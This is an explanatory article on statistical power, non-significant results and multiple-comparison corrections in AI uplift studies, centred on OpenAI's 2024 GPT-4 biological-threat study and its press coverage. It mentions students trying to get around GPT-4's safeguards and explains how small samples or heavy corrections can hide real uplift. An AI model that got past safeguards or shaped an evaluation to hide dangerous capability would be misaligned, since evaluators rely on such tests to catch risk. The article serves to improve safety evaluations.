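# Multiple-comparison corrections and conservative statistical tests in AI uplift studies

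## How an uplift study arrives at "no significant difference"

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task when they have an AI model in addition to their usual resources, such as the internet. In AI safety, the tasks are dangerous ones or harmless stand-ins for them, such as drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon or producing a benign virus in a laboratory. A model can do well on written biology tests and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory, so developers and governments want to see what people can do with it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners, describes such studies as increasingly informing decisions about AI.

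Uplift studies often report "no significant difference" as their headline result. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and for six of them the only verdict is "not significant". Whether that is good news depends on how many people took part and on the analysts' choices, such as how many comparisons to correct for and how strict a threshold to use.

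### Two groups and a score

An uplift study is designed like a randomised controlled trial in medicine. Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to a control group, which may use the internet, or a treatment group, which may use the internet and the model. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing which group it came from. The researchers then compare the groups' average scores, or their success rates if participants simply pass or fail. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared success rates in a trial where novices worked through a series of laboratory procedures.

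Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about causes. Some participants know more biology or try harder than others, but they are no more likely to be given the model. A gap between the groups can then come from the model, chance or both, and the statistical test assesses whether chance alone could plausibly explain it.

Measuring uplift requires only the two human groups, but Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a condition in which the model does the tasks alone. Researchers can then tell whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's output.

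Several problems can shrink the difference between the treatment and control groups' averages before anyone runs a statistical test, and no later analysis can restore it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, collects advice from people who have run uplift studies. Search engines now include AI features, so a control group with "only the internet" may get some AI help anyway. People in the treatment group often use the model less than the researchers expected, and may not realise that they can show it a photograph of their experiment. The model's safeguards may also make it refuse their requests.

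### An example with 25 people per group

Suppose a study has two groups of 25 participants, and graders mark each person's work out of ten. (OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threat information also had 25 people per group.) The control group averages 5.0 and the group with the model averages 5.8. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary, is 2 points in each group.

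A raw difference of 0.8 points is hard to judge, since another study might use a 100-point scale. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation to get the standardised effect, *d*, which here is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. With a true effect of 0.5, the average person with the model would outscore about 69% of the control group.

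The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that access to the model makes no difference. Even if that is true, two groups of 25 will almost never have exactly the same average. The standard error of the difference measures how large a gap chance alone typically produces. In units of the standard deviation it is

√(1/25 + 1/25) = √(2/25) ≈ 0.283,

or about 0.57 points on the ten-point scale. The observed gap of 0.4 standard deviations is 1.41 times as large. On a normal curve, about 7.9% of the area lies beyond 1.41 standard errors on the side that favours the model, so the p-value is 0.079. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. (This test is one-sided: it counts only gaps in the model's favour.)

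The researchers then compare the p-value with a threshold called alpha, which they set in advance, usually at 0.05. They call the result significant if the p-value is below alpha. In the example, the p-value is 0.079, so they report no significant difference, even though the people with the model scored 0.8 points higher. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, a guide for health policymakers, describes the 5% cut-off as arbitrary.

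Alpha is also the accepted rate of false positives, or Type I errors. If the model makes no difference, 5% of such studies will still find significant uplift. A false negative, or Type II error, occurs when uplift exists but the study doesn't find a significant result. Alpha alone doesn't determine how often this happens. It depends on the study's power, which is the probability of a significant result when an effect of a given size exists.

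In the example, a one-sided test with an alpha of 0.05 requires the observed gap to exceed 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.465 standard deviations, or 0.93 points. Suppose the model's true effect is *d* = 0.5, or one point. If researchers repeated the study many times, the observed gaps would scatter around one point with a standard error of 0.57, and about 55% of them would exceed the 0.93-point threshold. The study's power is therefore about 55%, so it would miss this medium-sized effect nearly half the time. Correcting for multiple comparisons would raise the threshold and reduce power further.

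The same calculation gives the power for other group sizes and effects. The figures use the normal approximation, which slightly overstates power for the smallest groups.

| People per group | Power if *d* = 0.2 | Power if *d* = 0.5 | Power if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 56% |
| 25 | 17% | 55% | 88% |
| 50 | 26% | 80% | 99% |
| 100 | 41% | 97% | over 99% |

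Vaccaro and colleagues found the table's group sizes of 8 and 10 in two evaluations by the AI company Anthropic, one on acquiring an infectious virus and one on questions relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People who run uplift experiments told McCaslin and colleagues that the experiments are long and expensive, and evaluators may have to limit their sample for that reason alone.

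Power always refers to a particular effect size, so a small study can work well for someone who worries only about enormous uplift. With 25 people per group, the power is about 97% at *d* = 1. But if such a study finds no significant difference, the researchers can conclude only that they did not find enormous uplift, because they had little chance of detecting a small effect.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

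A finding of "no significant difference" does not establish that there is no difference. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers misread their non-significant results this way. An analyst calculates a p-value by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot then serve as evidence that it is true. A low p-value casts doubt on that assumption, but a high one may mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one, and the p-value alone cannot distinguish between the two.

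The 0.079 in the example is also easy to misread. It is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model has no effect. It is not the probability that the gap is a fluke, which can't be calculated without some prior view of how plausible uplift was. Even people who know better confuse the two. *There was no difference (p = 0.079)*, a short article that rightly objects to treating non-significance as equivalence, puts the probability of a false positive at 7.9%.

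A confidence interval is more useful than either verdict. *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* defines it as the set of possible population values that are consistent with the data. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed effect, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of studies. In the example, the interval is 0.4 ± 0.55, or −0.15 to 0.95 standard deviations. In points, the model's effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 1.9. The interval includes both zero and effects that are large by Cohen's convention.

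Two studies can both report "no significant difference" even when one provides much stronger evidence against an uplift than the other. For example, both might observe a gap of exactly zero, one with 25 people per group and the other with 250. The smaller study's confidence interval would run from −1.1 to +1.1 points, so a medium-sized uplift of one point would remain possible. The larger study's interval would run from about −0.35 to +0.35, which rules out an uplift of that size.

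Published results with "no significant difference" can still be consistent with a large effect. Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI models completed the core laboratory workflow 0.79 times as often as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, the ratio that means no difference, but it also allows for more than a doubling. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table, people who drafted bioweapons acquisition plans with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as the control group. The table lists this result as "not significant" because the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from no effect by the usual standard.

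The same basic design can also produce a clearly positive result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the low end of that interval is a large uplift, so a sceptic would have to challenge the tasks or the participants rather than attribute the result to sampling error.

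A null result is reassuring if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift is below the smallest uplift anyone would worry about. Otherwise, the study has not settled the matter, whatever its p-value. Equivalence tests are a separate, formal way to test whether an effect is smaller than a stated bound.

### Who has to prove what

The usual statistical rules put the burden of proof on whoever claims an effect. A researcher with a new teaching method has to show that pupils learn more with it, and until the data are hard to explain otherwise, others may assume it does nothing. This rule is sensible in a field where many researchers hope their new methods work. It also discourages sloppy work, because a researcher who tests the method on too few pupils will probably fail to show that it works, and so has a reason to run a larger trial next time.

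The null hypothesis in an uplift study is that the model gives no dangerous help, so the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects that it does. Unlike most researchers, a developer who wants to release the model hopes to find no effect. Few participants, noisy grading and a stricter significance threshold all make "no significant difference" more likely. With a true effect of *d* = 0.5, a study with 100 people per group would miss it 3% of the time, and a study with 8 per group would miss it about 74% of the time. This bias towards reassuring results doesn't require bad faith, since developers may choose small studies simply because they are cheaper.

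Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that uplift research should "invert the usual priorities of behavioral science", because overlooking a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, recommends requiring p-values below 0.005 for novel claims about the impact of AI. This threshold is ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, on the grounds that the field is young and false positives set bad precedents. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since the guidelines cover AI trials in general, including those where researchers may be tempted to overclaim a benefit. But they do conflict for trials of dangerous uplift, where an evaluator has to choose between them.

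A non-significant result means that the test failed to reject a hypothesis, not that the model is safe, and somebody still has to decide what to do. The harm seems to come from pairing the usual test with a policy of going ahead unless the test finds something. If a developer's policy were instead to hold a model back until the evidence ruled out serious uplift, an inconclusive study would lead to caution, and the developer would bear the consequences of a weak study. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) makes a related point with a mathematical model in which the most dangerous capability that testers detect is only a lower bound on what the system can do. Finding nothing therefore does not reduce the upper bound.

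McCaslin and colleagues ask that reports be clear about what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show. Readers often cannot work this out themselves. Four of the nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' table, for example, are listed without a sample size.

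## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threat information

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which includes the sample size and the names of the statistical tests, was published by Tejal Patwardhan and twelve colleagues on 31 January 2024. They wanted to build a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model might be giving attackers dangerous help, so that caution and further testing were needed. They concluded that GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, provided "at most a mild uplift", and that none of the differences they found was statistically significant. They added in a footnote that one difference would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons.

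### Participants and tasks

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with PhDs in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to a control group with only the internet and the other half to a treatment group that also had GPT-4. That made four groups of 25, the same size as in the worked example above.

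Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each of OpenAI's stages of biological threat creation: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant attempted all five in random order. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median participant took a little over three hours, and two of the hundred did not finish.

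Students used the standard GPT-4, with its safeguards, while experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI would give the research-only version only to people it had vetted and could monitor in person. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

This makes it hard to compare the cohorts. If experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, the reason could be their expertise or their less restricted model. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. A keyword search found refusals (or technical errors that looked like them) in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts'.

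People in the treatment group were free to ignore the model, and some did. OpenAI still counted them in that group, partly because real attackers might also overlook a useful tool. This preserves the random assignment but dilutes any effect the model has on those who use it. OpenAI told the control group that any use of generative AI, including the AI features in search engines, would disqualify them, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens.

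### What the scores showed

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it had all the key steps), completeness (whether it had the practical details needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it took a novel approach). The other two measures were the time each task took and how difficult participants found it. An expert with a PhD in virology graded the answers without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an AI model.

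On the accuracy scale, a participant who missed an early step got no points for later ones. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule may well have widened the spread of scores among people with similar knowledge, which would make any given difference between groups harder to distinguish from chance.

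Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy than those without it, by an average of 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI was cautious about the completeness scores, since language models write long answers while people searching the web may not write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low in all groups. GPT-4 did not save time, and participants who had it did not rate the tasks as clearly easier.

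Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts, though by varying amounts. On the magnification and formulation tasks, students with GPT-4 matched the experts' baseline.

OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. A model can add less when the control group can find more with a search engine. A small uplift in this study therefore means only that GPT-4's answers did not improve much on what participants could already get, and the answers could still have been harmful.

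### The tests in the appendix

OpenAI describes its main statistical analysis in one short paragraph of an appendix. It ran a one-sided t-test on every measure, for each task and each cohort. A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the standard error, much as in the worked example, but accounts for the uncertainty of estimating the standard deviation from a limited sample.

OpenAI then compared the results with a Bonferroni-corrected threshold, and none of the differences were significant. The correction divides alpha by the number of comparisons, which keeps the probability of one or more false positives at or below alpha. OpenAI repeated the procedure with the Mann-Whitney U test, which uses the ranks of participants' scores instead of the scores themselves, and again found no significant differences. It also counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for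 accuracy and found no significant differences there either.

The text does not state how many comparisons OpenAI corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make

5 × 5 × 2 = 50

tests, and dividing the usual alpha of 0.05 by 50 gives a threshold of 0.001. Both figures are inferences from OpenAI's description. If it corrected for each cohort separately, there would be 25 comparisons and a threshold of 0.002. If it also treated each measure separately, there would be five comparisons and a threshold of 0.01. Fifty fits the wording best, because OpenAI refers to a single corrected threshold for all the tests.

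### Footnote C

The gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points are averages over five tasks, whereas the tests in the appendix compare the groups on each task. OpenAI reports the two averages in its main text and says that "these differences were not statistically significant". In footnote C, it acknowledges that "this difference would be statistically significant" if it had "only assessed total accuracy" and therefore made no adjustment for multiple comparisons.

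Unlike the reported analysis, this alternative combines the five accuracy scores into a total and drops the correction. Combining scores usually reduces noise, because good luck on one task partly cancels bad luck on another. The total might therefore have had a lower p-value than most of the individual tasks, regardless of the threshold. OpenAI does not report how much each change affected the result.

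It is also unclear which difference the footnote refers to. The sentence before it covers both cohorts, so "this difference" could be the one for the experts, the students or all 100 participants together. Some arithmetic helps narrow this down, if we assume that "significant" means a one-sided p-value below 0.05 and that scores vary about equally in both groups.

With 25 people per group, the observed gap must exceed 0.465 standard deviations to pass, as in the worked example. The students' gain of 0.25 points would pass only if the standard deviation of their average scores were below 0.25 / 0.465 ≈ 0.54 points, a remarkably narrow spread on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would pass with any standard deviation below about 1.9 points, which is much more plausible. Pooling the cohorts gives 50 people per group and an average gain of about 0.57 points, which would pass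 with a standard deviation below about 1.7. The footnote therefore probably refers to the experts or to both cohorts combined, and almost certainly not to the students alone.

If it refers to the experts, it also gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. To be significant at a threshold of 0.001, the gap would have to exceed 3.09 standard errors, or about 0.87 standard deviations. A result that passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.001 therefore implies a standardised effect between about 0.47 and 0.87, which is roughly medium to large by Cohen's convention. OpenAI's word "mild" suits a gain of less than one point out of ten, but it is a less natural word for an effect of that size.

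The actual p-value would settle much of this, but OpenAI does not report it. The appendix's table of effect sizes and p-values covers the separate analysis of high scores. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the study, complained that OpenAI had reported neither the p-value nor the test it used. He was right about the p-value, but the appendix does name the t-test. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix for raw data, from which others could in principle calculate the p-value, but no independent reanalysis that does this has been found.

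### OpenAI's caveats

OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants gave the study enough power to detect "only very large effect sizes". It did not define "very large" or give a power calculation, although it planned to use the data to choose sample sizes for later studies. The Bonferroni correction reduces power further.

Cost, time and the subject matter all limited the sample size. Participants in a study like this learn something about biological threats, and OpenAI wanted to be able to repeat it with new people for future models. Because other developers might run similar studies too, the total number of people exposed to this information could grow. OpenAI therefore tried to expose as few people as it could without ruining the experiment. This concern is reasonable, and it means that recruiting more people, the usual remedy for an underpowered study, carries its own risk.

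OpenAI also questioned whether its statistical methods suited the purpose. It noted that many modern methods aim to limit false positives, whereas in evaluations of model risk "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". An evaluation meant to warn of risks is of little use if it often misses them. OpenAI repeated the point in the appendix, directly after reporting that nothing was significant. It thus gave a good argument for not relying on the strict test it had used, but left the choice of a better one to future work.

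Even a statistically significant result would not have established how dangerous GPT-4 was. OpenAI did not know how much additional access to information would meaningfully increase risk. The study tested whether people could find and write down information, but did not require them to make anything. Participants also worked alone and did not have the months that a real group might have. The students were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so it declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

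OpenAI nonetheless wrote that access to the research-only model "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The same month, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had published a study in which small teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample, unrestricted model and different tasks and scoring might explain why it was less reassured.

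OpenAI also warned that future systems might give malicious people "sizable benefits". Its next study of this kind, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), kept the five stages but randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, and reported pass rates instead of average scores. For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models alone with long-form questions on the same stages and found that they seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five. That evaluation had no human control group, so it measured the models' abilities rather than uplift.

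OpenAI later classified its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, this means OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. In the 2026 trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with newer models outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks where the researchers could compare the two groups. The GPT-4 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, regardless of how its statistics are interpreted.

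### How the press reported it

At the top of the page, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy", then added that the uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive". "At most" suggests an upper limit, but a study that can detect only very large effects cannot establish that the true effect is mild. Walsh objected to the words "threat creation" because the experiment tested only access to information.

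OpenAI made an even broader claim in its social media announcement, which Silicon Republic reproduced. It described "current models" as "at most, mildly useful" for this kind of misuse, although the study had tested only GPT-4.

Many headlines then reported a small measured uplift as a small risk. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quoted the warning that the finding was inconclusive but did not mention statistical significance. The headline of Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) attributed to OpenAI a prediction it had not made. Quartz went further and opened with the claim that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, before giving OpenAI's more cautious interpretation.

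A DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, drew the strongest conclusion. It reported that the experts' gain of 0.88 points was not significant, then in the next paragraph treated the study as evidence that GPT-4 was "no more likely than web search" to help someone build a bioweapon. This is the common mistake of reading a non-significant difference as no difference.

Some reports also got details wrong. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* described the experts' gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale as "an 8.8% increase in accuracy". But 0.88 points is 8.8% of the full scale, not an 8.8% improvement on the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 5 points, for example, the improvement would have been 17.6%. Gizmodo and Bloomberg also gave the impression that everyone in the treatment group had the unrestricted model, when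 the students, whose gain was smaller, had used a version with safeguards.

Other outlets kept closer to what the study reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* gave the gains for both cohorts, said they were not significant and called the results preliminary at best, but it did not mention footnote C.

The Verge's *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* reported that GPT-4 had given "all participants" a statistically significant advantage in total accuracy. That is one possible reading of OpenAI's phrase "this difference", but OpenAI never specified that it meant all participants. Looking back in March, Walsh described mixed reactions and wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction. That claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which conceded this only for total accuracy, not for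 completeness or the other measures.

Later researchers have included the correction when describing the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, lists OpenAI's finding in a table of earlier uplift studies as "At most mild uplift; not sig. after correction".

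## How correcting for many comparisons raises the bar

The usual 5% rate of false positives applies to one test at a time, and most uplift studies run several. Suppose a model makes no difference to anything, and researchers run 50 tests with an alpha of 0.05. On average, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of the tests will come out significant anyway. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability of at least one false positive is

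1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

With ten tests it is 40%, and with five it is 23%.

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of comparisons, which is a set of tests that statisticians judge together. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a note in the medical journal *BMJ*, warns against making much of a single significant result among many non-significant ones, since it may be the one in 20 that chance would produce.

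Comparisons add up quickly in an uplift study because researchers may use several tasks, several ways of scoring each one and more than one kind of participant. Some comparisons are easy to overlook. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020) point out in *Dealing with multiple testing* that choosing between a linear and a logarithmic scale, or deciding which variables to include, also creates a multiple-testing problem.

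### The Bonferroni threshold

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities (the union inequality). If one event has a probability of 3% and another 4%, the probability that at least one happens is at most 7%. It is lower if they sometimes happen together, because the sum counts those cases twice.

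Suppose researchers run *k* tests, and the model truly makes no difference in *m* of them. With a threshold of α/*k*, each of those *m* tests has a probability of at most α/*k* of a false positive. By the union inequality,

P(at least one false positive) ≤ *m* × α/*k* ≤ α,

where the last step holds because *m* cannot exceed *k*.

This proof does not require the tests to be independent. It also works for any value of *m*, so the guarantee holds when the model helps with some tasks and not others. Statisticians call this strong control of the familywise error rate.

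If the tests are independent, the correction is almost exact. Fifty tests at a threshold of 0.001 have a familywise error rate of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%, close to the intended 5%.

### What the correction costs

With a stricter threshold, the study misses more real effects. The table uses the earlier example, with 25 people per group, one-sided tests and the normal approximation.

| Comparisons | Threshold | Power if *d* = 0.5 | Power if *d* = 0.8 | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | People per group for 80% power at *d* = 0.5 |
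|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 88% | 0.70 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 29% | 69% | 0.90 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 21% | 60% | 0.97 | 94 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 9% | 40% | 1.11 | 124 |

With 25 people per group, the standard error is 0.283 standard deviations, so a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations is 1.77 standard errors. With 50 comparisons, the observed gap has to exceed 3.09 standard errors. Chance therefore has to add at least 1.32 standard errors to the true effect, which happens about 9% of the time.

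A study like this would miss a medium-sized effect on any given measure 91% of the time, and a large one more than half the time. The smallest effect it could reliably detect is 1.11 standard deviations, which would mean the average person with the model outscored about 87% of the control group. Using a t-test instead of the normal approximation lowers the power for 50 comparisons and *d* = 0.8 to roughly 34%.

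The first few added comparisons reduce power the most. Going from one comparison to five cuts power at *d* = 0.5 by 26 percentage points, and going from five to 50 cuts it by another 20. An analyst who trims a family from 50 comparisons to ten therefore recovers fewer than 20 points.

Researchers can restore the power by recruiting more people. At *d* = 0.5, correcting for 50 comparisons raises the number they need from 50 per group to about 124. A study with four groups would need about 496 participants instead of 200.

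The correction also makes an improvement harder to detect when researchers add measures that they don't expect to change. Suppose they expect a model to improve only the accuracy of people's answers, by *d* = 0.5. With accuracy as the only measure, the study has a 55% chance of detecting the improvement. If they add four other measures, such as how original the answers are, and correct for all five, the chance falls to 29%, even though the accuracy scores are the same.

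A developer who hopes to find no uplift could run many tests, report all of them and correct scrupulously for the total. The analysis would look rigorous, but the correction would make any real uplift harder to detect. The developer might also do this innocently, since there are good scientific reasons to measure several things. Corrections are meant to prevent the opposite problem, in which researchers run many tests and announce whichever one worked.

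Researchers can avoid most of the penalty by naming a primary outcome, the study's main measure, before they see the data. Pawitan and Sjölander illustrate this with a cancer drug trial that compared patients on ten characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for an index of how well patients could function. Multiplying each p-value by the number of tests is equivalent to dividing alpha by that number. Here, 10 × 0.007 = 0.07, so nothing was significant after correction. If the researchers had declared the index their primary outcome in advance, its p-value would have needed no correction and the result would have been significant.

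Extra measures can also make uplift easier to detect, if the model affects them too. Suppose the true effect is *d* = 0.5 on all five measures and the tests are independent. Each test has a 29% chance of passing the corrected threshold, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.712⁵ ≈ 82%, compared with 55% for a single uncorrected test. So the correction does the most harm when uplift is concentrated on one measure, or when somebody wants to know about one particular task.

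### When outcomes are correlated

The measures in an uplift study are rarely independent. Someone who writes an accurate answer will often write a complete one, and a good biologist will tend to do well on every task. If better biologists are assigned by chance to the group with the model, several tests may give false positives at once. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it clusters them in fewer studies, so a given study is less likely to have any.

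The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for correlation between measures. In the extreme case where five measures are perfectly correlated, all five tests give the same result, so they amount to one test. The correction still sets the threshold at 0.01, which makes the familywise error rate 1%. Researchers who had decided to accept a 5% rate would be running a test five times stricter than they intended.

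The next table shows the actual familywise error rate after a Bonferroni correction when the model has no effect, assuming one-sided tests and the same correlation between every pair of outcomes.

| Correlation | 5 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

With five moderately correlated tests, the correction is only slightly too strict. The excess strictness grows with more tests and stronger correlation. Results from different people, such as students and experts, are not correlated in this way, so a family of tests that covers both groups is less redundant than the same number of tests on one group.

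Correlation between outcomes also makes an uncorrected analysis less error-prone than the 92% figure implies. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that correlated outcomes still inflate the error rate, but may do so less than independent ones.

### Other ways to correct, on one list of results

Several methods lose less power than Bonferroni. To see how they differ, suppose an uplift study has five laboratory tasks, with the p-values below. Without correction, four of the five would be significant at 0.05.

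| Task | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Planning | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Culturing | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Purifying | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Ordering supplies | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Significant results** | | **1** | **2** | **3** |

**Holm's procedure** starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The smallest p-value, 0.004, is below the first threshold of 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so it is significant. Four tasks remain, so the next threshold is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and 0.011 is below that too. Culturing, at 0.028, is above the third threshold of 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167, so the analyst stops and declares culturing and the other two tasks non-significant.

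The familywise error rate stays at or below 5% even though the threshold relaxes. Suppose the model makes no difference on *m* of the tasks. When the analyst reaches the first of these tasks, all *m* are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05 / *m*. By the union bound, the probability that any of the *m* p-values is that low is at most 5%. If none is, the analyst stops before declaring a false positive.

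Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave an example with ten tests. There was no effect in four of them, an enormous effect in another four, and an effect of three standard errors in the remaining two. The probability of detecting both of the three-standard-error effects was 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's procedure. Holm argued that his method should replace Bonferroni wherever Bonferroni was used, and Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, likewise called Holm's method "uniformly better".

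Holm's first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so if no result passes under Bonferroni, none will pass under Holm. Holm also noted that his procedure does not give narrower confidence intervals.

**The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Letting Go of Multiplicity Control* (2021) describes how the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The analyst starts with the largest. Here, 0.30 is above 0.05 and 0.045 is above 0.04, but 0.028 is below 0.03. Culturing is therefore significant, and so is every task with a smaller p-value, even if it missed its own threshold. Planning, for example, would still have been significant with a p-value of 0.025.

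If all five p-values were 0.04, every task would be significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but none would be under Bonferroni or Holm. That seems sensible, since five fairly low p-values together are harder to attribute to chance than one.

*Multiple comparisons*, a page in an online handbook of biological statistics, describes the procedure as more powerful than Bonferroni, but it gains that power by giving a weaker guarantee against false positives. Suppose a study has 20 independent measures, and the model has an overwhelming effect on ten of them and no effect on the rest. The ten certain results relax the threshold for the others to about 0.0275, and the probability of at least one false positive rises to about 24%. A researcher screening for leads might accept that, because most of the positive results would still be correct, but it is less acceptable if a single false positive would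 trigger a high-stakes decision.

**Resampling methods** account for correlation by estimating the threshold from the study's data. The researchers keep each participant's five scores together but shuffle the labels that indicate who had the model. Any difference between the shuffled groups must then be due to chance. They run the five tests on the shuffled data, record the smallest p-value and repeat the process thousands of times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of those smallest p-values fall below.

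If every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.8, the threshold would be about 0.019 instead of 0.01, and both troubleshooting and planning would pass. With 25 people per group, the power to detect *d* = 0.5 on a given task would be about 38% instead of 29%. If the tasks were uncorrelated, the threshold and power would be almost the same as before. Outsiders usually can't run this analysis because they need each participant's scores.

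Researchers can combine resampling with Holm's idea of relaxing the threshold after each rejection. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives a general proof that such step-by-step methods control the familywise error rate. The main condition is, roughly, that rejecting one hypothesis never makes the tests of the others stricter.

**A fixed testing order** avoids dividing alpha. Before the study, the researchers rank the tasks by importance. They then test the tasks in that order, each at the full 0.05, and stop at the first that is not significant. If they had ranked the five tasks in the order of the table, four would be significant, as many as with no correction. If they had put ordering supplies first, they would have stopped there and could not have claimed a significant result on any task, even troubleshooting, which had a p-value of 0.004.

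The familywise error rate stays at 5% because the first false positive can only happen at the first task on which the model truly makes no difference. That task gets one test, with a 5% chance of a false positive, and the researchers go on to later tasks only if that error occurs. The method suits a study whose designers have a firm view about where uplift would matter most. If they guess badly, testing may stop before it reaches a task with real uplift.

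### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think that researchers should not normally correct for multiple comparisons. Rothman (1990) made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He observed that each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive, however many tests researchers run. Correction reduces the chance of those errors but makes researchers more likely to miss real effects.

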